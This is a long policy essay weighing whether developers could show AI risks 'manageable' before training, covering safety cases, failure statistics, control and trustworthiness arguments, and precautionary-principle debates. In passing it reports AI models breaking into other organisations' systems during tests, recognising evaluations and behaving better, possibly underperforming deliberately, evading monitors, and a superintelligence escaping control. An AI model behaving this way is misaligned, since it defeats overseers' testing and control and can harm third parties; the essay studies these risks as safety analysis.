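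Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, had a similar worry about the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* quotes Ball as writing that he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply opposed ever building it. The condition, which he summed up as "until proven safe", bothered him because he didn't see how research could continue under it.

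The critics' arguments are each partly right, but they count against different parts of the standard. Together, they seem to leave a developer with no way to comply. Critics say that a developer can't find out what a model can do until it has trained the model, and that nobody can add up all the good and bad effects of a tool with millions of uses. They also say that no realistic number of tests can rule out a one-in-a-million catastrophe, and that regulators have no agreed method for judging the evidence a developer does have.

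### Dangers that appear only after training

Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that people won't truly understand the effects of advanced AI until they have created it. Ball made the same point in a 2025 debate with Tegmark (Liron Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). He thought someone would have to build at least big parts of a superintelligence and study them in a constrained setting to learn whether it is safe, because nobody could find out by speculating.

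Developers can predict some things about a model in advance. OpenAI forecast quite accurately how well GPT-4 would guess the next piece of text in a collection of computer code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But developers can't tell from such a forecast whether a model can plan a cyberattack, and they have often found new abilities only after training.

Howard also thought that evidence before training was unnecessary. A model is a mathematical function that turns some numbers into others, so he argued that it can't cause harm until someone uses it, and that governments should regulate the use. This became harder to believe after Anthropic's Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Testing is a kind of use, but developers have to test a model to find out what it can do, so some of the danger comes before any customer is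 involved.

Tegmark answered Ball with the example of nuclear reactors, saying that a company has to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it gets permission to build. That figure is a benchmark, not the legal test, but he is right that regulators examine a reactor's design before anyone builds it. AI developers don't have a theory as good as the one reactor engineers have, so they have to rely much more on their experience with smaller models.

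A developer could make better use of that experience by training a model in stages. Suppose it plans to use 100 times as much computation as it used for its last model. Once it had used as much as the last model took, it could stop each time the total doubled, which would divide the rest of the training into seven stages. At each stop it would test the partly trained model and would need evidence only about the next doubling, a much smaller extrapolation than from the old model to the final one.

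Staged training helps only if the tests catch the danger in time. If each stage carries a 1% chance of a disaster that the tests miss, seven stages carry a chance of almost 7%. A dangerous ability could also appear between two tests, or after training, when the developer connects the model to new tools. The developer must also be willing to abandon a run that may already have cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

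### Showing that a general tool does good

Howard pointed out that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly compared trying to build a model nobody could misuse to trying to build a computer nobody could use for bad things. The same explanation of how a lock works can help a locksmith or a burglar, and the model often can't distinguish between them.

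Ball applied this to regulation. He said the Federal Aviation Administration requires a manufacturer to prove specific claims, such as that the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard, rather than that a plane will never crash. He doubted that anyone could write equivalent requirements for a system that does almost everything. He also expected that a regulator with such wide authority would come under pressure to reject models that cost people their jobs, and that established businesses would use the regulator to block competitors.

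*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a Persuasion article critical of a superintelligence ban, notes that AI able to design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against every such virus. To show that the overall effect was positive, a developer would need to know which would happen first, and how often.

Tegmark's answer was to specify the harms society won't accept and make the developer show that it has kept them small enough. The regulator could ask whether a model would teach terrorists to make biological weapons, for example, without asking whether it would be good for the economy. The law also wouldn't have to define superintelligence, which Ball thought would be very hard to do without banning useful systems.

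*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, supports this approach. It accepts that some precautions belong in the way people use a model, but argues that others make sense in the model itself. A model without useful information about making nerve gas can't help anyone make it, whoever the user is and whatever story they tell.

If the letter's demand for "positive" effects means a good result for society as a whole, the critics are right that no developer could show this. Inventors of earlier general-purpose technologies couldn't have shown it either. But a developer doesn't need to add up every effect to show that particular dangers are manageable.

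### Three million clean trials

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, which means that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance of getting no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually want 95% confidence, so they look for the failure rate at which a clean record this long would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

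When p is small, the solution is close to:

p = 3 / n

After 300 trials without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, the limit that Wasil and colleagues suggested for a loss of control, it needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. For one in a million, it needs about 3 million.

A company can run 3 million short conversations automatically, so the number of trials is not always an obstacle. But a popular service might answer a billion requests a day, and at a failure rate of one in a million it would fail 1,000 times a day. Some risks also can't be tested in short trials. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative limit of one in 10 million per year on the chance that a system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. To show from the system's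 record alone that it meets this limit, the developer would have to run it for 30 million years without such an event.

The trials also have to resemble real use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways they may fail to. Testing might miss a rare input that makes the model misbehave badly, or millions of users might put more effort into getting round the model's safeguards than a small team of testers did. Three million versions of the same question also provide much less evidence than 3 million independent trials.

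Other industries have the same problem with rare failures, and they solve it by testing the parts of a system and combining the results, as engineers do with a reactor's fault trees. No manufacturer flies an airliner for 3 billion hours to show that a catastrophic fault happens less than once in a billion hours. Suppose an AI model refuses dangerous requests, and a separate program checks its answers and blocks any that are dangerous. If each safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, and they fail independently, they will fail together less than once in a million attempts. The developer needs only 3,000 trials of each without a failure, or 6,000 in all, though its confidence in the combined figure falls to about 90%.

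This calculation depends heavily on the safeguards failing independently. If a trick that defeats the model also defeats the checking program one time in 100, the combined failure rate could be as high as one in 100,000, ten times the calculated rate. Shared weaknesses are likely when the checking program is another AI model trained on similar text. A developer can show that a risk is very small without running millions of trials, but only if it has good reason to think its safeguards won't fail together.

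### Arguing without an agreed test

Regulators can't apply a standard if they don't know what counts as meeting it. The Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* argues that traditional safety standards are inadequate for AI because one model may work in many high-stakes settings at once.

Ball thought good technical standards come from experience. People use a technology, courts deal with the harms, industry settles on better practices, and governments eventually write them into law. He expected this to take a decade or more for AI, and thought officials who wrote standards without that experience would produce unrealistic ones. Tegmark replied that superintelligence might arrive before the standards did.

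Safety cases offer a way to judge evidence before there is an agreed test. The regulator sets the goal, and the developer has to explain why its own system meets it. The UK's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries adopted them after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that companies were following detailed design rules without thinking hard about whether their systems were safe.

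Suppose a company wants to offer a chatbot to the public for a year. Part of its safety case might be:

claim: the chatbot won't enable a person with no scientific training to make a dangerous virus

argument: making the virus requires a difficult laboratory technique, and the chatbot can't teach it to a beginner, even with its safeguards removed

evidence: beginners who used an unrestricted version to learn a harmless technique of the same difficulty did no better than beginners who used a search engine, and independent virologists agree that nobody can make the virus without the technique

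A reviewer can look for a weakness in each part. There might be another way to make the virus, or the beginners might have done better if someone had shown them how to get good answers from the chatbot. The case also covers only one use of the system, so the company would need a new argument if it later connected the chatbot to laboratory robots that could perform the technique. Buhl and colleagues assume a system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing case, so a gap in the argument counts against the developer.

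A full safety case would need many arguments like this. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer define the system and the decision it faces, list the outcomes it must prevent, and justify its assumptions about the setting, such as the assumption that nobody can steal the model. The developer would then divide the system into parts and assess the risks from each part and from their interactions. For example, one copy of a model might write a harmful program and another copy might approve it.

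The assumptions about the setting matter because of a danger Howard raised. He argued that a company can make a general model safe only by giving the public a restricted service, while the company's own staff keep the full version. A safety case that covered only public use would omit what an employee or a thief could do with the full version.

Safety cases can also go wrong. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective, but there is little empirical evidence for this, and some critics think they give a false sense of security. Because a company has a reason to leave out the weak points, Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators also review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, so that the two sides compete as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues point out that the UK's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their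 inventors meant them to replace safety cases.

### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could make into four kinds, and expect developers to move from one to the next as AI becomes more powerful.

In an inability argument, the developer argues that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, even without safeguards. Testers think of ways the model could cause one and design tasks that stand in for the dangerous steps. If the model still fails after the developer trains it specifically to do those tasks, it probably can't carry out the real steps. This is the easiest kind of argument to make, and it would cover most chatbots, but it stops working once a model becomes good at something dangerous. An inability argument about hacking could not work for Mythos, for example, which Anthropic withheld from wide release in April 2026 because of its ability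 to carry out cyberattacks, as Miotti recounts in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*.

A control argument is that the model could cause a catastrophe if it were free to act, but safeguards prevent it. The developer assumes the model is trying its best to do harm, and has testers play the model's part. For example, the testers might try to send a stolen file out of the company while a monitoring program watches. The great advantage of this approach is that the developer doesn't need to know what the model wants. However, the testers have to be about as good as the model at finding ways round the safeguards, and no tester could match a superintelligence at that.

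If a model is too capable to control, the developer has to argue that it is trustworthy, meaning that it could cause a catastrophe but won't. The main difficulty is ruling out that the model will behave well only until it gets a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues think this will probably require fundamental research advances.

The last kind of argument is deference, in which people rely on AI advisers to judge whether another system is safe, much as regulators already rely on human experts. But someone first has to show that the advisers are trustworthy, so deference can't replace research on how to show that.

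Clymer and colleagues rated 16 arguments on how practical they are, how strong they could be and whether they would work for very powerful AI. None got full marks on all three. Buhl and colleagues similarly wrote that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous abilities.

### Making the case before training

Most work on AI safety cases is about the decision to release a model, whereas the letter's standard applies to development. Clymer and colleagues focus on deployment, including use inside the company, and mention only that developers could adapt their method to training. Buhl and colleagues also use release as their main example, but they think safety cases could inform a decision to begin a training run. They note that developers in some fields write a safety case before they build anything and update it for as long as the system is in use.

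Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should always work this way. They write that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because test planes didn't crash. They complain that AI safety cases often show only that testers found nothing wrong with the finished model. In their view, this could lead to "paper safety", where a company uses the safety case to approve a decision it has already made. They want developers to consider, for example, whether to leave dangerous material out of the training data, or whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to read.

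Their criticism supports the letter's demand for evidence before training, but it doesn't show that the evidence would be strong enough. An aerospace engineer can calculate how a different alloy will change the strength of a turbine blade, but an AI developer has only a rough idea of how a change in the training data will affect a model's behavior. A record of careful decisions shows that the developer tried to reduce the risk, but not how much risk is left.

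A safety case for training can make a narrower claim than a safety case for release, though. The developer has to show that people can train and test the model without losing control of it, but not yet that the model will be safe for millions of users. It could argue from the results of smaller models and the amount of computation in each stage, and it could keep the training computers off the internet. This is the best answer to the argument that dangers appear only after training, because the developer can be confident that it will contain a danger before it knows exactly what the danger is. Amodei seems to think that some assessment is possible before training. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, in November 2026 he proposed a law that would require one before companies trained advanced models.

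### How biologists resumed their experiments

The biologists who paused their recombinant DNA work before the Asilomar conference took much the same approach. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or inserting DNA from viruses that cause cancer in animals. Many laboratories used *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and the scientists feared that an altered strain might escape and make people ill. Nobody had fallen ill from such an experiment, and the likelihood of it happening was unknown.

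At Asilomar in February 1975, seven months after Berg's letter, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules in June 1976. These banned the most worrying experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of laboratory security, from ordinary benches to sealed rooms. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, bred a strain of *E. coli* that needed chemicals it was unlikely to find outside a laboratory, so that it would die if it escaped.

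The scientists had arranged the work so that a mistake would probably stay in the laboratory, without first proving that altered bacteria were harmless. They then used the experiments to learn more. In one, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found them far less dangerous than some people had feared. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1979.

The recombinant DNA case is a good answer to Aaronson's question about whether precaution would apply forever. The biologists resumed most of their work within a year, under rules that loosened as the evidence improved. Even the critic who argued against a superintelligence ban in Persuasion lists recombinant DNA among the technologies that governments have handled with standards and approvals.

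AI is harder to contain, however. Bacteria don't look for weaknesses in a laboratory's security. They can also do useful work in a sealed tank, and by 1982 a company was selling human insulin made this way. A chatbot in a sealed room is of no use to the public, so its developer has to give up most of the containment to get most of the benefit. The NIH also paid for much of the research, so it could enforce the rules by threatening to withdraw funding. No government agency has that kind of influence over the largest AI companies.

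### Models that recognise tests

The evidence that developers can gather has been getting worse. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and that this can make them behave better. A clean test record may therefore show little more than how a model behaves when it thinks someone is checking.

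Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Of 3 million clean trials, only 30,000 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. By the 3/n rule, the developer can be confident only that the failure rate in those conditions is below one in 10,000, rather than the one in a million it seemed to have shown. In practice the developer won't know the 99% figure, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

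The problem is worst for arguments that a model is trustworthy, because these rely on its good behavior in tests. It matters less for control arguments, where the developer assumes the model is trying to do harm. For inability arguments, a model might deliberately do badly on a test, but training it on the dangerous task makes that harder to keep up.

Control arguments have a different weakness. They often depend on monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing and why from its outputs and reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitoring program can check it for signs of a harmful plan. When Clymer and colleagues rated their 16 arguments in 2024, monitoring and readable reasoning were two of the three that did best overall. But in September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, was harder to monitor than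 earlier models. Developers are therefore losing some of their best evidence as their models become more dangerous.

None of this makes the standard impossible to meet. A developer could choose a design that is easier to monitor, as Feakins and colleagues suggest, even if that makes the model less capable. But a company racing its rivals has a strong reason not to, and a standard that depended on such choices would need someone to enforce it.

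### If nobody can show that it is safe

Critics fault the standard because no demonstration could satisfy it. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), Roman Yampolskiy and his co-author attribute this to the nature of superintelligence. They argue that people can control such a system only if they can explain its choices, predict them and verify both the explanations and the predictions. Nobody can fully explain the choices of today's models, and a person would have to be as intelligent as a superintelligence to predict exactly what it would do. Yampolskiy concludes that the problem of controlling a superintelligence that improves itself has no solution. He also places the burden of proof on companies, so on his view no company could ever be entitled to build one.

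His argument doesn't prove that control is impossible, because people can sometimes predict a result without predicting the steps. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't guess the grandmaster's moves but knows who will win. The example isn't reassuring, since the stronger player wins, but it shows that someone could in principle be confident about where a system's choices will lead without knowing each choice.

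Developers can also choose which system to build. Mathematicians have proved that no method can tell, for every possible computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Programmers still write programs that they can prove will stop, by keeping them simple enough to analyse. A developer might similarly build only AI systems that people can verify. People can't verify today's neural networks in this way, so the approach would require a different kind of AI and wouldn't help a company that wants to build a larger version of its current model.

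Yampolskiy also rejects merely probabilistic confidence when the stakes are so high. But he accepts that even mathematical proofs give only probabilistic confidence, so nothing could meet his requirement. Mowshowitz, who supports a ban on superintelligence under present conditions, takes a more reasonable position. He doesn't think anyone can ever prove that a superintelligence is safe, and would require developers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most other dangers.

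A person can support a ban without believing that control is impossible. Miotti wrote in June 2026 that no technical solution was in sight, and concluded that governments should prohibit superintelligence. Aaronson attributes a similar view to followers of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI. They would resume development only when people understood AI well enough to explain mathematically why it wouldn't do anything bad. Aaronson doesn't share this view, but he considers it consistent and thinks it answers his question. Even Amodei accepts part of the reasoning. He wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Amodei would therefore continue until he had evidence that safety was impossible, while the letter requires a developer to stop until it has good evidence of safety.

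Supporters and critics can agree that nobody knows how to show that superintelligence is safe, yet draw opposite conclusions. The supporters have the better argument when a failure could kill everyone. A rule isn't faulty just because nobody can satisfy it. Tegmark noted that no private citizen may buy a hydrogen bomb, however careful they promise to be, and few people would call that law unreasonable. But if a rule stopped every tutoring program and translation tool because none could satisfy it, that would be a very good reason to change it.

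A ban might prevent a superintelligence from designing the vaccine that the critic in Persuasion hopes for. But Tegmark thinks people could get many of the benefits from AI tools that they can control, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and helps researchers discover drugs. He may be too optimistic about how much such tools can do, but they show that some progress is possible without superintelligence.

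### Which risks are "manageable"?

Whether a developer could meet the standard depends on what "manageable" means. If it means that nobody could ever use a system to cause harm, all four objections succeed. No general tool could meet that standard, regardless of testing or argument.

The standard could instead mean that the chance of a catastrophe is below some very small limit. The objection about general technology does not rule out this reading, because the developer only has to consider particular catastrophes. The developer of a weak model could meet the standard today by arguing that the model is unable to cause them, and can make that argument fairly well before training if the model will be no more capable than existing ones. For a much more capable model, the objections about testing and the lack of an accepted method are still very strong. The developer would need either safeguards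 that it knew to be independent or a theory of how the model works, and in 2026 developers had neither.

The most practical reading of "manageable" is that people can notice a failure, contain it and repair the damage. A developer could meet this standard before training by working in stages on isolated computers, and before release by limiting who may use the model and for what. The developer wouldn't need 3 million trials without a failure, since society can tolerate a higher failure rate when people can recover from the failures. Regulators could use a safety case to judge the evidence. Scientists can agree on precautions before they know how large a risk is, as they did with the recombinant DNA rules.

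This reading works for most AI systems but not for a superintelligence that could permanently escape human control. Nobody could repair that damage, so its developer would have to show that the chance of an escape was extremely small. The answer to Aaronson's question, then, is that companies could continue to build most kinds of AI under the standard but would have to wait to build superintelligence until researchers had found a way to show that an escape was that unlikely. Nobody knows how long that would take.

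## Is the standard applied selectively?

A rule that permits most AI but holds back superintelligence treats some risks much more strictly than others. Critics have complained about selective treatment since the week the letter came out. They accused its supporters of fearing future systems while leaving today's alone, of building AI themselves, and of demanding proof that the inventors of electricity or the internet could never have given. The most serious complaint is that supporters want proof that building is safe but not that pausing is safe. If a pause has to pass the same test, the standard may forbid pausing too.

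### Future systems and present harms

The letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. Its authors, who include Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, objected in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded, that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" from AI. They meant that companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to build products, that synthetic media was polluting public information, and that a few people were gaining too much power.

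They blamed longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future, for drawing attention to imaginary "digital minds". They also thought talk of such minds leads people to trust chatbots too much and makes the software seem responsible for harm its builders should answer for. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

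In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agreed that misinformation, work and safety were three of the main risks of AI, but thought the letter focused on a speculative version of each. For example, it warns of machine-made propaganda, although propagandists find it much harder to spread lies than to write them. People were already suffering from the more mundane problem of believing chatbots that were wrong. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice, and later found errors in 41 of them.

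The letter asks whether we should automate away all the jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed instead to artists whose pictures companies had used without payment, and to workers who earned less than $2 an hour filtering toxic material for ChatGPT. They also worried less about losing control of civilisation than about hackers taking over someone's AI assistant to steal personal data. None of these harms required a model more powerful than GPT-4, so a pause on training more powerful models would not have prevented them.

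The letter's critics are right about the pause. The Future of Life Institute's staff replied in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that AI systems "of any capacity" cause harm, including discrimination and damage to workers, and that people can work on present and future dangers together. They added that the institute had supported the EU's AI Act and action by US regulators against misleading claims about AI. The letter also calls for liability for harm and for watermarks that identify synthetic media, which "Stochastic Parrots" had also proposed. In October 2023 the institute published a joint letter with the youth organisation Encode Justice about present harms and emerging threats.

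The letter addresses some ongoing harms, but it treats them as much less urgent than the risks of more powerful models. It calls on companies to stop training such models immediately, but sets no deadline for its remedies for existing products.

The letter said that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control the AI systems of 2023, so it is hard to see how GPT-4 could have met its demand for well-justified confidence. Yet it did not call for GPT-4 to be withdrawn, and it said people could enjoy an "AI summer" with the systems they already had. Supporters can reply that GPT-4 needed less evidence because it was too weak to cause a catastrophe. That is a good reply about extinction but a weak one about propaganda and lost jobs, which the letter lists in the same paragraph and which existing models could already cause.

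The critics had their own proposals for existing products. DAIR's statement says the companies that build and deploy AI tools should be responsible for making them safe, and calls for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred product safety and consumer protection rules, which would differ between a search engine and a medical assistant. They thought containment was hopeless because anyone with a 2020 laptop could already run a compressed model in the same class as OpenAI's older GPT-3.

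These critics want developers to bear the burden of proof for today's products as well as for future systems. Evidence about today's products is much easier to get. An editor can count the errors in 77 articles, but there are no comparable data on how often a superintelligence would escape human control.

Their division between real and speculative harms has held up less well. Anthropic's Claude models caused real harm when they broke into other organisations' systems, but models acting without permission had sounded like science fiction in 2023. The break-ins happened during testing, so a consumer protection law that covered only finished products would not have applied to them.

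### Musk and xAI

Musk registered an AI company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023 and was its only director, according to Verdict. The same report says he signed the letter calling for a pause about two weeks later, on 22 March, which is the date printed on the letter. The filing became public in April, when eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* described the new firm as an apparent rival to OpenAI.

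By then Musk was looking for investors and had acquired thousands of Nvidia processors, according to a Financial Times report that Fortune (2023) cited when xAI launched in July. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and co-wrote one of the papers that the letter cites as evidence of AI's dangers, became an adviser to xAI. Musk also continued to warn about those dangers, calling the chance that AI would destroy civilisation "non-trivial" in an April interview that Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* previewed.

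Musk did not break the terms of the pause by registering a company and buying chips, because the pause covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. xAI released its first model in November 2023, after the six months would have ended, and the company itself said the model was weaker than GPT-4. But Musk was still preparing to compete with labs he had publicly asked to pause.

One critic suspected a commercial motive before X.AI was public knowledge. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, from 30 March 2023, argues that the pause would mainly have stopped OpenAI, since GPT-4 was thought to be the most powerful model, and would have given other companies, many of them employers of signatories, time to improve their products. A limit set just above the leading model does help the companies behind it. The Future of Life Institute's staff thought six months was too short for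 anyone to catch up, but rivals could still have narrowed the gap.

This is a fair complaint about the pause but a weak objection to the standard, which would apply equally to xAI and OpenAI.

Musk's behavior doesn't show that the standard is wrong, since a standard can be right even if its supporters don't follow it. His position might even be consistent, if he wanted everyone to stop but preferred to compete if they wouldn't, just as a fishing captain can support a quota for the whole fleet and keep fishing until there is one.

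That defence only excuses a developer for refusing to stop alone. The standard also requires evidence about each system, which a developer can gather whatever its rivals do. Musk's signature is also weaker evidence of how worried well-informed people were, given that he was about to build AI himself. And if someone who thinks AI might destroy civilisation builds it anyway, it would be naive to expect companies to follow the standard voluntarily.

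### Electricity and the internet

Opponents of restrictions on AI often point to older inventions that frightened people. *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, a 2026 article in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes a nineteenth-century cartoon in which a crowd watches the corpse of a telegraph lineman smoulder in a tangle of electric wires. Its author is glad that nobody imposed a moratorium on electricity in 1889. The article is mainly about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but a short passage uses the comparison against Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to stop building AI data centres until the country has strong safeguards. The argument would apply equally to the letter. Howard's remark that nobody can guarantee the safety of a computer or a pen and Cowen's defence of the printing press are similar.

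Supporters can answer that the letter demands more confidence when a system's potential effects are larger. Electrical accidents killed people one at a time or, at worst, in a fire. If the worst electrical accident of 1889 could have killed 100 people, a society that holds expected harm constant could accept a chance of that accident 80 million times higher than the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people alive today. On this calculation, electricity could have met the standard with fairly ordinary precautions.

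Under the letter's standard, confidence must increase with the magnitude of a system's "potential effects". This answers the charge of selectivity only if "effects" means harm. Read literally, the standard would have required Thomas Edison to have more confidence than nearly any inventor before him, because his invention was going to be so useful. No sensible supporter would want that. The required confidence has to grow with the damage a system could do, especially damage that nobody could repair.

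The internet is a harder test. In 1969, when engineers first linked two distant computers on the network that grew into it, the worst likely result was that one of them would crash, so they could have met almost any safety standard. The network then grew through thousands of small additions, none of which looked dangerous, until it could carry fraud and propaganda to billions of people. A standard applied to one system at a time would have let the internet through. This should reassure anyone who fears that the standard would have blocked it, but it also means the standard can fail to prevent harms that build up slowly, which may include some of the harms to work and politics that worried the drafters.

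People have singled out other technologies besides AI. The letter's last footnote gives human cloning, changes to the genes that people pass on to their children, gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them) and eugenics as examples of things society has paused. The "Stochastic Parrots" researchers objected to calling eugenics "potentially catastrophic" because it has already done enormous harm. None of the four is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and AI Snake Oil's critique adds that language models are far cheaper to build than clones or nuclear weapons, and therefore harder to contain. Still, the examples show that governments and scientists sometimes apply stricter rules to research they consider unusually dangerous.

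The history of electricity also helps the supporters more than Reason's article suggests. After linemen died in New York, the city sent crews to cut down unsafe overhead wires, and many streets went dark. Officials stopped the dangerous installations but let the technology continue. If "manageable" means that people can notice a failure and contain it, the standard requires roughly the same for AI that people can switch off and repair. New York could do this because a bad wire stays where it is until someone cuts it down, but an escaped superintelligence might not stay in one place.

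### Would the standard forbid a pause?

Sunstein's objection to precaution is more fundamental, because it applies even when the danger is serious. *Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2005) argues that the strongest forms of the precautionary principle are incoherent because there are risks on all sides. If a government bans a pesticide that might be harmful, farmers may switch to something that is also harmful. If people avoid flying because planes crash, they drive, and cars crash too. A rule against taking uncertain risks therefore forbids every option, including doing nothing.

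Sunstein's most striking example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. President George W. Bush defended it by arguing that it would be too late to act once a threat had fully materialised. Sunstein points out that environmentalists reason in essentially the same way about pesticides and global warming. But the invasion was dangerous too, so the principle that seemed to require it also counted against it.

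In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects only to some forms of precaution. He calls the weak version in the Rio Declaration sensible, and takes from the legal scholar Richard Stewart a list of four versions, ordered from weak to strong. Stewart's "prohibitory" version forbids an activity that might do substantial harm unless its supporters can show that it presents "no appreciable risk". The letter's standard is close to this, but it tolerates manageable risks and also requires good effects.

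A simple version of the rule shows how Sunstein's argument applies to AI. Under it, nobody may do anything that could plausibly lead to a catastrophe until someone has shown that the risk is manageable.

A company wants to train a model much more powerful than any that exists. People might lose control of it, and nobody can show that they won't, so the rule forbids the training.

The government therefore considers a pause. Careful companies would obey it, but a less careful developer, perhaps in another country, might carry on, take the lead and lose control of its own system. Reason's article similarly warns that a moratorium would give America's rivals a dangerous advantage. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so the first model trained afterwards might be a bigger and more dangerous jump. People would die waiting for cures. Nobody can show that all these risks are manageable,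 so the rule forbids the pause.

The rule also forbids a compromise such as letting only the most careful company continue, because that company might make a mistake, thieves might steal its model, or its owners might use it to gain power over everyone else. The government is then left with no option the rule allows. Even doing nothing is forbidden, since that would let the training go ahead.

A comparison of the risks can give an answer where the rule can't. Suppose the leading company is careful, and there is a 5% chance that its next model causes a catastrophe. If everyone pauses, safety research reduces the chance to 2%. But there is a probability r that a careless rival ignores the pause and builds first, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. The overall chance with a pause is:

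0.2r + 0.02(1 − r) = 0.02 + 0.18r

This is below 5% only if r is less than one in six. If the rival is as careful as the leader, so that its risk is also 5%, the pause reduces the danger unless the rival is certain to ignore it. The worry about rivals therefore depends on both how careless they are and how likely they are to ignore the pause. These numbers are invented, but anyone who recommends or rejects a pause needs some view about the real ones.

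The Future of Life Institute's staff replied in 2023 that a six-month pause was too short for others to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by launching a system that may be uncontrollable. The first reply is reasonable for a six-month pause, but it doesn't defend a standard that could hold companies back for decades. The second is probably true of a superintelligence that escapes, but it will deter only rivals who believe it. A government that thinks it can control the system, or that its enemies are about to build one, may go ahead anyway.

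### Risks that people leave out

A strong precautionary principle may forbid everything, yet many people find it useful. Sunstein argues that this is because they notice only some of the risks. In *Behind the Precautionary Principle*, a chapter of his 2005 book, he writes that the principle gives guidance only if the people applying it "wear blinders", and he lists five habits of thought that act as blinders.

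People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they notice what a new technology might take away and overlook what they would miss without it. They think nature is kind and human inventions are dangerous. They judge a risk by how easily they can remember an example, which is why plane crashes worry them more than heat waves. They focus on the worst outcome without considering how likely it is. They also overlook the new risks a rule can create elsewhere.

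A supporter of the letter could fall into all five. Someone who pictures a world without superintelligence as safe may forget about pandemics and nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that films had primed people to imagine killer robots. The letter has two sentences about building powerful AI but none about what rivals would do in the meantime.

The same habits can also make people too relaxed. AI has never caused human extinction, so the danger is harder to imagine than a plane crash, and an investor who stands to lose money from a pause will notice that loss first. Opponents of a pause can also forget about probabilities. Reason's article says a moratorium would be "disastrous for the human race" but doesn't estimate how likely that is. It uses the precautionary principle against a pause much as the pause's supporters use it against AI.

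Governments are also selective about which risks they treat with caution. Sunstein notes that Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, but less cautious about mad cow disease. He thinks no country is, or could be, cautious about everything. If he is right, the letter's supporters can't be faulted much for being selective, but they should still explain why they chose this risk.

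### Gardiner's core cases

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts that a strong precautionary principle can't apply everywhere and tries to find the cases where it can. He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why nobody should always follow it. Suppose one option gives you 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, and another gives you 15 if things go well and 5 if they go badly. Maximin picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even if things will almost certainly go well.

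Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. In such cases, people can't reliably estimate the probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, the alternatives have possible outcomes they could not accept, and the threats are realistic. He thinks buying insurance meets these conditions, and that many arguments about climate change are really about whether they hold.

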